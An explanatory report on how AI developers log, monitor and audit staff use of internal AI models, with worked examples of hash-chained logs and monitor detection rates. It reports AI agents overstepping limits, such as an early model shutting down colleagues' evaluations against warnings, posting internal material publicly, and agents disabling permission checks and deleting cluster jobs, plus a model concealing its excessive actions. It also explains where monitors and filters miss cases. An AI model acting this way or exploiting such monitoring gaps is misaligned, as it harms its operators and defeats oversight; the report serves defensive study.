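# Internal audit of how AI developers' staff use powerful AI tools

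## What staff can do with internal AI systems, and what an audit of that use is

Companies that develop artificial intelligence use their own models before selling them, and sometimes instead of selling them. Employees and contractors write code with these models, test them and give them long tasks to carry out alone. An internal audit of that use checks afterwards whether people followed the company's rules and whether its controls worked. Hospitals and surveillance agencies have audited their staff's use of sensitive systems for years. AI developers are newer to it, and most of what outsiders know about their practice comes from the developers themselves. The most important measure of such an audit is whether it deters people from misusing a powerful model, or at least catches those who do.

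Staff here means the employees and contractors, including executives, who can use a developer's internal AI systems. An internal model is either one the developer has not released or a released one that runs inside the company with more access or fewer safeguards than the public gets. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, distinguishes internal models from public ones in the same way.

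### How internal use differs from public use

Staff get access to models before the public does. According to Delaney and colleagues, OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its public launch, and the interval between internal use and launch has since shortened.

A well-documented recent case is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The company gave its staff an early version on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model on 7 April. According to the system card (the developer's report on its tests of a model), Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned known Firefox flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview did so reliably, though in a test that left out some of the browser's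 defences. The company decided against general release and offered the model to selected partners for cybersecurity work only. By then its own staff had been using the model broadly for weeks, often with more permissions and less human involvement than they had allowed earlier models.

Before that internal release, Anthropic held a 24-hour review, its first for that purpose. The reviewers wanted assurance that the model would not damage the company's infrastructure. The risk that staff might misuse a tool that finds security holes in major browsers is separate and needs its own controls.

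Some models are never released. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Zvi, describes a "Model 2" that Anthropic intends to keep for internal use and that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview.

Staff can also use helpful-only models, which follow instructions that the released versions would decline. Developers need them for testing because they can't measure a model's knowledge of viruses if it refuses questions about them. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview in a trial of this kind. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that companies accept the risk partly because the users are employees rather than anonymous strangers. This is usually reasonable, but without refusals, only access limits, rules and the chance of later discovery can stop or deter harmful requests.

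Staff may also be able to do things with an internal system that chatbot customers mostly cannot. The system may read the company's private code, write experimental code, start training runs on its computing clusters, process sensitive company data and call on other AI systems. Kwon and Casper add that some employees can rewrite the standing instructions that shape how a model behaves.

Contractors can also have special access. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes roughly 50,000 people who worked on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. The filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on any of their chats there. Outside vendors had vetted the workers. Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts it still had and found no evidence of concerning misuse, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's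 August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's account.

### Staff misuse, and how it differs from a misbehaving agent

Staff misuse means using an internal AI system for a purpose, or in a way, that the developer's rules or the law forbid. Its four kinds differ in motive, and therefore in how hard the person tries to hide it.

The mildest misuse comes from curiosity or convenience. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, two weeks before the article appeared. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used leaked knowledge of the company's past practices to guess where the model was, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).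 They then used it regularly, though reportedly for simple jobs such as making websites, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. Anthropic said that nothing indicated activity beyond the vendor's systems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Only the contractor's part is staff misuse, since the others were outsiders who used that person's access. rud.is's account of the August report appears to describe the same episode. It says that contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw in a platform to obtain an access key, and that Mythos Preview remained accessible for about two weeks. The users seem to have been harmless, but a thief could have got in the same way.

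This example of use for private gain is hypothetical, for lack of a real one. An engineer has an internal model search a popular program for an unknown flaw, then sells the flaw to a broker. Nothing inside the company breaks, and the victims are outside it.

Security specialists worry most about espionage and sabotage. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes a hypothetical insider who gives a foreign government a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or who removes the model's safety filters and uses it to run a massive cyberattack. Delaney and colleagues add that a disloyal employee could sabotage research by poisoning training data so that later models are flawed. They also cite Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company acknowledged that defending against sophisticated insiders required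 more security than it had yet achieved.

Leaders can order misuse too. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apollo Research, warns that a company with highly advanced internal AI could accumulate power undetected, to the point of disrupting democratic institutions. This scenario is hypothetical. A definition of misuse has to mention the law as well as the developer's rules, because the executive who orders the misuse may also write those rules and may have authority over the auditors.

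In all four kinds, a person chooses the forbidden act. An AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, can also break rules that its user meant to follow. One Anthropic researcher asked an early version of Mythos Preview to end a single evaluation that had stopped producing useful results. It took down all similar evaluations that anyone in the company was running, despite specific warnings to be careful. Another early version posted internal technical material on a public website against the user's intent. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that either user did anything wrong. To distinguish agent misbehaviour from staff misuse, an investigator needs evidence of what the person asked for and knew.

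Sometimes the evidence an audit needs does not exist. rud.is recounts a case from the August report in which an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The company was not logging this employee's AI use, and its automated monitoring did not cover it. Old instructions that nobody had revisited led the agent to start further agents with their permission checks switched off. One of these deleted a large number of jobs on the cluster, which is how people found out. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but says it cannot confirm this.

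Nothing in the account suggests that the employee wanted the jobs gone. The most likely explanation is an accident by the agent, with some carelessness by whoever left the old instructions in place. But an employee who did want the jobs gone could have caused the same damage and told the same story, and Anthropic would have had no record to contradict it. Kwon and Casper point out that a person with the right permissions can redirect an internal system toward harm either deliberately or through a badly written prompt.

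### Means, motive and opportunity

Delaney and colleagues group the evidence on how likely serious insider misuse is under means, motive and opportunity, headings they take from forthcoming work by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. An insider needs all three, so a developer can argue that its internal use is acceptably safe by showing that one is missing. Delaney and colleagues still want evidence on all three, in case one argument fails.

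A person's means are their own skill plus whatever the internal model adds. If a public model would have helped as much, the internal one has created little new risk. Developers can measure what the internal model adds by running controlled experiments that compare how far people get with a dangerous task when they have the model and when they have only public tools. They can also test whether the model refuses clearly harmful instructions from authorised staff. A helpful-only version cannot be relied on to refuse them.

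The motive category covers background checks for high-risk jobs, the record of security violations (malicious or not), the number of people the company's insider-risk process flagged in a given period, and strong deterrence. Delaney and colleagues concede that even the best personnel security would miss some foreign agents. Their examples of motive include grievance, misguided ideology, espionage and sabotage. They don't include curiosity, probably because the guide is about catastrophic harm, so an episode like the forum's use of Mythos Preview fits the scheme poorly.

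Opportunity takes in the most practical detail:

- who may use the model, fine-tune it or touch its weights, and how many people hold each level of access
- how many people can use versions with reduced safety filters
- whether the company logs every interaction and searches the logs for unusual patterns
- whether a sensitive operation needs more than one person's approval
- whether security testers have tried the case of an insider who has an intelligence service behind them.

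An audit can reduce the opportunity to act undetected, and it may weaken the motive of anyone who fears discovery, but it doesn't change the means. Delaney and colleagues expect safety arguments based on a lack of means to be the most likely to erode as models improve, which would make opportunity and motive more important. Their scheme is a template for what developers should report, though, and nobody has tested how well it predicts who will misuse a model.

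### What an audit is

Several other activities resemble an audit. Suppose the engineer with a software flaw to sell works for a developer that does all of them.

A preventive control stops an act before it happens. When the engineer asks for a helpful-only model, for example, the system withholds it until a second person approves. In offline monitoring, which happens after the act, an AI model screens the stored transcripts and flags the search for flaws, and a human reviewer reads the flagged transcript some days later. An investigation reconstructs an event once somebody knows that it has happened. In a risk report, the developer describes how dangerous it believes its models are and which safeguards it relies on.

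An audit can begin without any suspicion. For example, twice a year auditors might take the list of people with helpful-only access, compare a sample of their use with the reasons they gave for needing it, and check whether the monitoring flagged what it should have. A known incident can also trigger an audit, in which auditors ask how many similar cases there were and why the controls missed them.

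Anthropic's recent publications contain an example of each of the neighbouring activities. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a preventive control for tests, a classifier that blocks an agent's attempt to escape the test environment before the action runs. Anthropic also extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents, and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, Anthropic signed an agreement for an independent investigation by METR, which gives METR access to transcripts and employees for an initial eight weeks. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published alongside Mythos Preview, is a report on the model's risks, not on staff conduct. Delaney and colleagues propose that developers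 add a confidential annex on insiders for regulators, which goes beyond what current law on internal use requires.

These examples mostly concern what agents do. Monitoring designed to catch misbehaving agents may miss an employee who asks an agent for something forbidden, because the agent is behaving exactly as instructed.

For an audit to constrain staff, seven things have to happen in order:

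1. Record: the developer stores who used which system, when, with what input, output and actions.
2. Detect: a monitor, an auditor or a colleague picks out the misuse.
3. Investigate: someone establishes what the person did, and whether they meant to.
4. Sanction: the company imposes a consequence, from a warning to the loss of access or the job.
5. Report: the finding reaches people with the power to act on it, such as the board or a regulator.
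6. Remediate: the company changes the rule, the system or the access that allowed the misuse.
7. Follow up: a later audit checks whether the company made the change and whether the misuse fell.

If any link fails, the later ones have no effect. Investigators cannot examine use that nobody recorded, and a finding that a manager sets aside does not change any system. Small weaknesses also compound. If each of the seven links held 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about 48% of the time (0.9^7). This figure is only an illustration, because real links are not independent: a company that keeps poor records probably investigates poorly too.

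When jobs were deleted on Anthropic's cluster, there was no record to show what the agent was trying to do, so the investigation could not settle the question and any sanction would have rested on guesswork. The damage still alerted the company to the problem, and rud.is reports that Anthropic now has blocking controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping their permission checks. An engineer who sells a software flaw or a spy who copies a file leaves no such damage inside the company, so both detection and investigation depend on the record.

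## What is recorded about staff use, and what is missing from the record

Anyone investigating a suspicious session needs to know who was using the model, what that person asked for and what the system then did. Software companies routinely store some of this to find bugs and bill for computing time. Records kept for those purposes can easily leave out what an auditor needs, such as the reason for a request or the safeguards active when the model answered it.

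### What a usable record contains

Identity is the hardest item to record correctly. A log that shows only an account or an access key doesn't establish who used it, because several people can use the same credential. The contractors who obtained a key to Anthropic's models in April 2026 are an example. The log should also link agents' actions to the person responsible for them. If an engineer's agent starts ten more agents, every action of all eleven should be linked to the engineer.

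How serious a request was depends on the model version and the safeguards in force. A question about a toxin is much more serious if a helpful-only model answered it in full than if the public model refused it. Safeguard settings need their own entry because a company can change them without changing the model. A reviewer who wrongly assumes the filters were on will take the absence of warnings as a sign that nothing harmful was requested.

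When staff use an agent, the log needs to include the commands it ran, the files it opened and the results it got back, as well as the inputs and outputs. Inputs and outputs alone are not enough, because an agent may describe its work as tidying up while it deletes somebody else's files. If the model writes out its reasoning before it acts, the log should include that too, although the reasoning may not accurately explain why the model acted.

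A stated purpose is a short reason that the user gives before starting, for instance that they are testing whether a new model answers questions about viruses better than the last one. An auditor can compare it with what the user then did. Users can lie about their purpose, but a false reason given in advance is evidence of intent, and it is harder to explain away than one made up afterwards.

The company also has to decide how long to keep these records. rud.is reports that Anthropic is moving towards keeping customer data from its most capable models for 30 days, because attackers can split a harmful project into requests that look innocent individually. Anthropic says it caught several attacks only by looking across many requests. Staff could split up a project in the same way, and a 30-day log would never hold all of a project that an employee spread over three months.

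### How a company can make alteration detectable

A log is of little use against people who can edit it, and AI developers employ many skilled engineers. The usual starting point is append-only storage, which allows new entries but blocks changes to old ones until their retention period ends. An administrator may still be able to bypass this restriction, but hash chaining makes such changes visible.

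A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length, called a fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to write a second text with the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, the system computes each entry's fingerprint from the entry's text and the previous entry's fingerprint.

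Suppose an engineer who wants to find a software flaw to sell leaves three entries in the log. The fingerprints in this example are invented and have two characters each, whereas real ones commonly have 64.

| Entry | What it records | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Engineer opens a session with a helpful-only model | 00 | 4F |
| 2 | Engineer asks for an unknown flaw in a popular browser | 4F | 7C |
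| 3 | Engineer closes the session | 7C | E1 |

The engineer later rewrites entry 2 as a request for help with a routine software test. The altered text has a different fingerprint, say B3, but entry 3 still contains the original fingerprint, 7C. Anyone who recomputes the fingerprints will find the mismatch.

A more careful engineer would also rewrite entry 3, making the whole chain consistent but changing its last fingerprint from E1 to, say, 9A. If the system had sent E1 to a separate team that evening, comparing the two fingerprints would reveal the change, because the engineer cannot alter the other team's copy. The same comparison would reveal that an engineer had deleted the last entry, because the chain would then end in 7C.

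Whoever holds the fingerprints doesn't need to be able to read the transcripts, so a company could deposit the fingerprints with an outside auditor and reveal almost nothing about its research. It could also delete old transcripts on schedule without breaking the chain, provided that each entry holds the transcript's fingerprint and the transcript is stored elsewhere.

Hash chaining protects entries once they are in the log, but it cannot reveal that an entry was never made or was false from the start. In the two failures that Anthropic has described in most detail, the problem was missing entries, so tamper-proofing would not have helped.

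### What developers say they log

The best comparison of logging across companies comes from a questionnaire for the *AI Safety Index* (2025), in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks, has experts grade AI developers. The questionnaire asks companies which safeguards they require when they deploy a frontier model broadly inside the company. The options include logging all inputs and outputs and keeping them for at least 30 days, analysing all internal interactions for abnormal activity (including harmful use), and restricting helpful-only models to staff who apply with a legitimate research need and get access for a limited time.

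Broad deployment means that many teams can use the model for normal work. The institute defines access for the few teams that test or develop a model as a separate level, so a ticked box doesn't show what happens during the earliest period of use. None of the three questions on internal deployment is about protecting logs from alteration.

The Future of Life Institute has three companies' answers on record from summer 2025. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, ticked all five listed safeguards, including 30-day logging and limits on helpful-only models. xAI ticked only 30-day logging. OpenAI ticked none and referred to its Preparedness Framework, a public safety policy. The policy requires additional safeguards during development for models that have reached a "Critical" level of capability or that the company expects to reach it. OpenAI said it had no model at that level at the time.

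The winter 2025 survey covered five companies. OpenAI repeated its reference to the framework. Google DeepMind wrote that its approach was "nuanced" and depended on the product, the type of harm and the use. xAI, Anthropic and Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, gave two more answers between them. Both answers claimed limits on helpful-only models. One also claimed safeguards that act while a model is running, and the other claimed 30-day logging. Only one of the five companies therefore claimed the logging, which means that xAI or Z.ai, or both, had dropped a claim made that summer.

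The survey in the next edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), was less informative about logging. Four of the nine companies (Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) did not respond, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Of the five that did, only two appear to have answered the question about internal safeguards.

In its answer, OpenAI pointed to a system that monitors its internal coding agents. The monitor, a powerful reasoning model, runs on all "standard" deployments of those agents and receives the whole conversation, the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. This comes close to the content an auditor would want for that kind of use. OpenAI did not mention how long it keeps the records, who gets helpful-only models or what happens outside standard coding agents. It also wrote that internal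 deployment deserves attention because a capable model might sabotage research or copy itself out of the company, "not because of misuse". Still, the monitor also raises alerts about possible breaches of internal security and compliance policies, so it could catch some staff misuse.

The second answer is probably Z.ai's, because it closely matches what Zhipu ticked in summer 2025. The respondent claims 30-day logging and analysis of all interactions, but no longer lists limits on helpful-only models. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta seem to have left the question blank.

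A blank is weak evidence that a company keeps no logs. Anthropic, for example, has published a good deal elsewhere about how it monitors internal use. Nobody outside the companies checks the answers, so a tick is also weak evidence that staff use is logged. A company could tick the box in good faith even if its log didn't cover a few employees with unusual permissions.

### Whether a company should log everything

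Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, argues in *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* that companies should at least log all internal use of frontier models. After reviewing public materials, he advises readers to assume that a company cannot see all internal uses of its models unless it specifically says it can.

Adler's argument rests on the point that AI, unlike most products, can endanger outsiders before it is released. A car maker can drive a faulty prototype around its own grounds without endangering anyone outside. Adler compares AI development to a biology laboratory, where a lapse can let a pathogen out. AI companies use unreleased models to write security-critical code and analyse the results of safety tests, so a model that misbehaved could weaken the controls meant to contain it. One reader of his article thought a test flight was a better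 comparison, since a plane can hurt people on the ground.

Later tests support him on that point. According to rud.is, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a challenge 122 times in July 2026 using models that had their safeguards removed and were deliberately given internet access. In ten of those runs, the models acted against real targets.

Adler wants companies to log all use, analyse the logs and follow up on worrying patterns. He expects they will soon also need controls that can intervene in real time. His main concern is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers do not share. Much of the same log would be useful for investigating staff, but it would also have to identify each user reliably and record their stated purpose. Those details matter less to somebody studying the model's behaviour.

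Of the objections to storing every record of staff use, cost is the easiest to answer. If exchanges on Anthropic's contractor platforms averaged 10 kilobytes, or about 1,600 words, all 133 million would take up 1.33 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Agents generate far more data because they read files and run commands for hours, but having models and people read the records costs more than storing them. A company can limit that expense by storing everything, screening only part of it, and returning to the rest when something goes wrong.

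Confidentiality is a more serious problem. A complete log puts the company's code, plans and customer data in one place, along with any dangerous answers that a helpful-only model gave, which makes it a valuable target for theft. In winter 2025, three companies told the Future of Life Institute that they neither logged nor kept what external evaluators did with their models before release, to protect the evaluators' intellectual property. OpenAI offered evaluators the option of no retention where this was technically feasible. Some of these evaluators had models with safety filters disabled. They are not staff, but the exemption shows that companies can put confidentiality ahead of logging even when the access is unusually sensitive.

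Employees also have reason to worry about privacy. People ask chatbots about their health, pay and quarrels with a manager. An employee who uses an internal model to draft a complaint to a regulator leaves a transcript that the company could search. This fear has some basis, because the 2026 index criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and for suppressing dissent in other ways.

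These objections support restricting who reads the log more than they support leaving it incomplete. A company can encrypt transcripts, require a stated reason and a second person's approval before anyone opens them, record who opens them, and delete them on a fixed date. The privacy objection is strongest for routine office use of an ordinary assistant, where a company could reasonably keep less. For helpful-only models, and for agents with access to sensitive systems, Adler's minimum seems right. The people who use them should know beforehand that the company records everything.

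### Anthropic's contractor platforms

For eleven months, Anthropic's biological filters did not run on its human-feedback platforms, the largest known gap of this kind. The Next Web reports that the vast majority of the roughly 50,000 contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models, not just rate a fixed set of answers. Anthropic also concedes in its August 2026 report that many of the vendors who vetted the contractors could not have screened out someone seeking to make weapons.

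A single setting that Anthropic had intended only for internal use caused the failure. It turned off both the blocking of dangerous answers and the logging of what the classifiers would have flagged, so no warning reached a reviewer. The raw transcripts still existed, but nobody had a reason to open them.

A platform with broken flagging produces no flags, just like a platform that nobody misuses. In this case, counting the flags might have revealed the fault. Some users were red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to draw harmful answers out of a model, and their work should have set off the classifiers regularly, so months without a single flag were suspicious. A company can also send a known bad request through each system every week and check that the flag arrives. Both checks work only if the system records flags regardless of the setting that controls blocking.

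After discovering the gap, Anthropic used the transcripts to reconstruct what the missing flags would have shown. It had its model Claude Sonnet 5 examine everything people had typed during the affected period for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises, which left 62. Staff read all 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have served a harmless or a harmful purpose.

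This is fairly good evidence that ordinary contractors did not misuse the models for biological work on any scale. Anthropic adds that most of the conversations were short, whereas it thinks meaningful help with a weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks. It thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised real-world risk.

The evidence is weaker for red-teamers, whose job was to ask dangerous questions. A malicious red-teamer would be hard to tell from an honest one, and a sample of 30 transcripts is small. If three of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had been malicious, a random sample of 30 would have missed all three about 78% of the time.

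The 757 transcripts from Anthropic's own teams are the most relevant to staff misuse, but The Next Web's account doesn't mention a human reading them. Most were presumably legitimate safety work. The reviewers could have checked this if each user had stated a purpose in advance.

The review was possible only because Anthropic had kept the transcripts. If it had deleted them after 30 days, the minimum in the Future of Life Institute's question, a review in April 2026 would have covered only about the last of the eleven months.

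Anthropic took the discovery as a sign that similar gaps probably exist. In its February 2026 risk report, it had not considered the human-feedback platforms as a source of risk, and it has since raised its estimate of the chemical and biological risk at that time from very low to low. Listing every system that gives people access to a model would have been a useful start.

Any late search through stored records has the same problem. After Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its model evaluations and reported three incidents, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, sent a follow-up letter asking which period, models and types of evaluation those runs covered. The office also asked whether Anthropic could now affirm that there had been only three incidents. Those runs concerned model behaviour, but an auditor of staff use would have to ask the company the same questions.

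### The deleted jobs on Anthropic's cluster

Anthropic could review the contractors' transcripts afterward, but it had no comparable record for the employee whose unlogged agents deleted jobs on a sensitive computing cluster.

Anthropic suspects that the agent removed other people's computing jobs by mistake, but nobody can rule out that the employee asked it to. The damage is also consistent with the agent removing them deliberately to free computing capacity for its own task.

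A complete log would probably have settled the matter quickly. The employee's instructions would show whether anyone had asked for a deletion. The agent's written reasoning might show which jobs it thought were its own, and its commands would show which ones it selected. Without that log, investigators have to work mainly from the damage. Computing clusters normally record which account deleted a job, but that record would not explain why an agent using the account deleted it.

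The gap coincided with use of very sensitive resources without permission checks, which is among the riskiest conditions a company could choose. rud.is reports that Anthropic's offline monitoring still does not cover all employees or all use on sensitive clusters. Anthropic also acknowledges that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring, and it has sensibly left the details out of the public version of its report.

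A high figure for overall coverage can therefore be misleading. Suppose a company logs 99% of its internal use, and the remaining 1% is by engineers with the broadest permissions on its most sensitive systems. Auditors who reviewed the logged 99% would learn little about the worst things that staff could do. They need the list of exemptions as well as the percentage.

Outsiders know about this case and the contractor platforms because Anthropic disclosed them. Zvi credits the company with voluntarily disclosing a lot, some of it alarming, and The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. These disclosures don't show that Anthropic keeps worse records than its competitors.

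### The charge against an OpenAI engineer

Even a complete log of internal AI use would miss what people do on other systems, and the evidence about one person can be widely scattered. One example is the case of Abdulrahman Alfozan, who worked as an engineer at OpenAI from July 2025. The FBI arrested him on 9 October 2026. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. He is charged with using or attempting to use a device to intercept oral communications, not with misusing a model. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indications that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

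Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and no court has yet tried the allegations. On 19 October Judge Alex Tse ordered him held without bail as a flight risk, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) reports that Tse released him on 24 November on a $1 million bond, half of it guaranteed by three friends. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*, which cites the New York Times.

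The week before the hearing, prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence of espionage, theft of trade secrets or work for a foreign government. But at the hearing they said they had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. They had also objected that the defence was treating an unfinished investigation as complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. His lawyer, David Rizk, told The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026) that he looked forward to defending the case. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

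OpenAI's own tools held part of the evidence. The Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man* reports that, according to the complaint, Alfozan asked a productivity tool which meeting rooms the company's leaders used and where they met outside partners. Prosecutors later cited more queries in an internal tool about meetings with a Saudi ministry and a Saudi state AI company, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, which relays reporting by Fortune. Employees routinely look up meetings and rooms, so a reviewer who saw these queries before anyone had found a recorder might well have passed over them.

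The more incriminating questions were in an outside chatbot account associated with Alfozan's wife. The complaint describes requests there about capturing audio, listening remotely and encrypting a memory card. According to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*, investigators connected the account to him because it shared several identifiers with his own. A log of OpenAI's internal systems would not normally include a family member's personal account. Even with full transcripts, prosecutors may have to prove who typed the questions.

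Physical searches produced the rest. The case began on 30 September, when OpenAI's security team found the recorder plugged in behind a television. The room had no camera, although other cameras had recorded Alfozan nearby. OpenAI then installed one, which allegedly showed him checking behind the television on 5 October. Later that day, security staff found a second, similar device in a bag he had left unattended. OpenAI recovered no files from the first device's memory card, but a prosecutor said at the November hearing that investigators had retrieved 540 recordings from one of Alfozan's devices. Dozens of these recordings allegedly captured meetings at OpenAI.

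OpenAI says it used its own AI product to identify the employee. It did not answer the Los Angeles Times' requests for more information, so outsiders cannot tell how much the work-tool records contributed. According to the published timeline, somebody had already found the recorder by hand before the records helped connect it to a person.

The outside account matters less when the misuse depends on an internal model. Many public chatbots can help someone build a recorder, but few if any can reliably find unknown flaws in a major browser. Someone who wants that help has to use the internal model, where the company can record the request. Once the model has produced a working attack, however, the person can copy it out and use a personal account to plan how to use or sell it. The internal log would then include the search for the flaw, which may look like ordinary security research, but not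 the plan to use or sell the attack.

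## How misuse is found in the records

Nobody could read everything that a large AI developer's staff do with its models, so developers have other AI models screen the logs and pass a small part of them to human reviewers. Suppose an engineer uses an internal model to find an unknown flaw in a popular browser and plans to sell the information. The log holds the whole session, unaltered. But the session must pass through selection, screening, a second filter, human review and escalation before the company acts on it, and it can be dropped at any of these stages.

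### From the log to a human reader

Only Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have published anything about their offline monitoring, according to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Anthropic's account is detailed enough to follow the engineer's session through.

The monitoring software first picks sessions, or single steps within them, at rates that depend on the kind of traffic. If it doesn't pick the engineer's session, nobody will read it unless something else draws attention to it. Some people's sessions may never be eligible. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, mentions a fairly small minority of employees who had opted out of monitoring of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Some of them worked with user data that needed more privacy protection than the monitor could yet provide.

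A monitor model then reads the selected text and flags anything suspicious. In tests that Anthropic described in February, the monitor flagged 91% of 187 artificial transcripts containing subtle attacks, and at least 98% of two smaller sets from outside researchers. These are good results, but all of the transcripts imitated a misbehaving model rather than a person misusing one. An engineer who misuses a model to find a browser flaw may look like someone doing security research.

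Most flags are false alarms, so a second filter discards the common kinds. In its April risk update, Anthropic said that this filter removed 95% of the flags from one of its two monitors. Some of the discarded flags are correct. Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake, and the monitor flagged both incidents, but the filter discarded the flags. Anthropic thinks this is probably because the filter concentrates on AI behaviour that could lead to catastrophe. For the same reason, it could discard flags about an employee's private business in software flaws.

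A summarising tool picks out the most worrying of the remaining sessions, and researchers read about 50 a week. They specialise in controlling AI systems that might not be trustworthy, and may not know who is assigned to which security project. If they don't, the engineer's session could pass as routine work.

The last stage is escalation, in which a worried reviewer reports the concern. Anthropic says that people report strange model behaviour on its internal Slack, and that staff then decide how much effort to put into investigating it. They are less likely to pursue rare failures with no clear path to a major incident. The company has not evaluated how well these investigations work. Slack is a sensible place to report strange model behaviour, but a reviewer who suspects a colleague needs a private route to security or legal staff, because the colleague may be reading the same channel.

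### Why most flags are false alarms

Misuse is probably rare, which makes it hard to find even with a good monitor. In an invented example, a developer's staff run one million sessions a week, 10 of which involve misuse. A monitor screens them all, catches 80% of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent sessions. A second filter then keeps 90% of the true flags and 2% of the false ones.

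| Stage | Sessions with misuse | Innocent sessions |
|---|---|---|
| In the log | 10 | 999,990 |
| Flagged by the monitor | 8 | about 1,000 |
| Kept by the second filter | about 7 | about 20 |

Without the second filter, fewer than one flag in a hundred is real. Reviewers who open 50 flags a week at random will find 0.4 cases a week on average (50 × 8 ÷ 1,008). With the filter, they have about 27 flags a week, 7 of them real, and can read them all, so they find about 18 times as many cases.

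A poor second filter is hard to notice. If it kept only 40% of the true flags, reviewers would receive about 23 sessions a week, 3 of them real. Their workload would hardly change, and they would have no way of knowing that the filter had removed 5 other real cases.

The result also depends heavily on the rate of false alarms. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of innocent sessions, the filter would pass about 200 false flags along with the 7 true ones, and 50 random reviews would find fewer than two cases a week. That rate is realistic, since Anthropic reported in April that its current monitors flagged about 1% of the internal traffic they screened. In February its single monitor produced roughly 10,000 flags a week, and a researcher read about 20 transcripts, or one for every 500 flags. The summaries presumably helped the researcher choose better than at random, but Anthropic did not measure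 by how much.

No developer appears to have published a rate of staff misuse, so the 10 in a million is a guess. The nearest available figure is for a model's behavior. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview was dishonest about its excessive actions, or tried to make them harder to notice, in fewer than 2 outputs per million. At rates like these, reading the log at random would almost never find misuse. Someone who read 50 of the million sessions each week would find one of the 10 weekly misuses about once every 38 years.

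### The chance of catching someone who does it repeatedly

An employee who misuses a model once may do it again, which gives the monitor more chances. Let *s* be the share of sessions that the monitor screens, *r* the share of screened misuse that it catches, and *k* the number of sessions in which the person misuses the model. The monitor catches any one of these sessions with probability *sr*, and misses it with probability 1 − *sr*. It misses all of them with probability (1 − *sr*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one catch is:

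1 − (1 − *sr*)^*k*

If the monitor catches 80% of the misuse it screens, the results are as follows.

| Share of sessions screened | Chance of a catch in one session | Chance of a catch in 20 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | over 99.9% |
| 25% | 20% | 99% |
| 5% | 4% | 56% |
| 0.2% | 0.16% | 3% |

Screening a quarter of sessions works nearly as well as screening all of them if someone keeps misusing the tool. If only 0.2% of sessions were screened, they would have a 50% chance of being caught after about 430 sessions of misuse.

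These are the chances of a flag, and people may not read every flag. If the second filter keeps 90% of true flags and people read everything it keeps, the 56% chance falls only to 52%. If they have time to read only one in ten of those sessions, it falls to 7%. Hiring reviewers can therefore do more good than improving a monitor that already works well.

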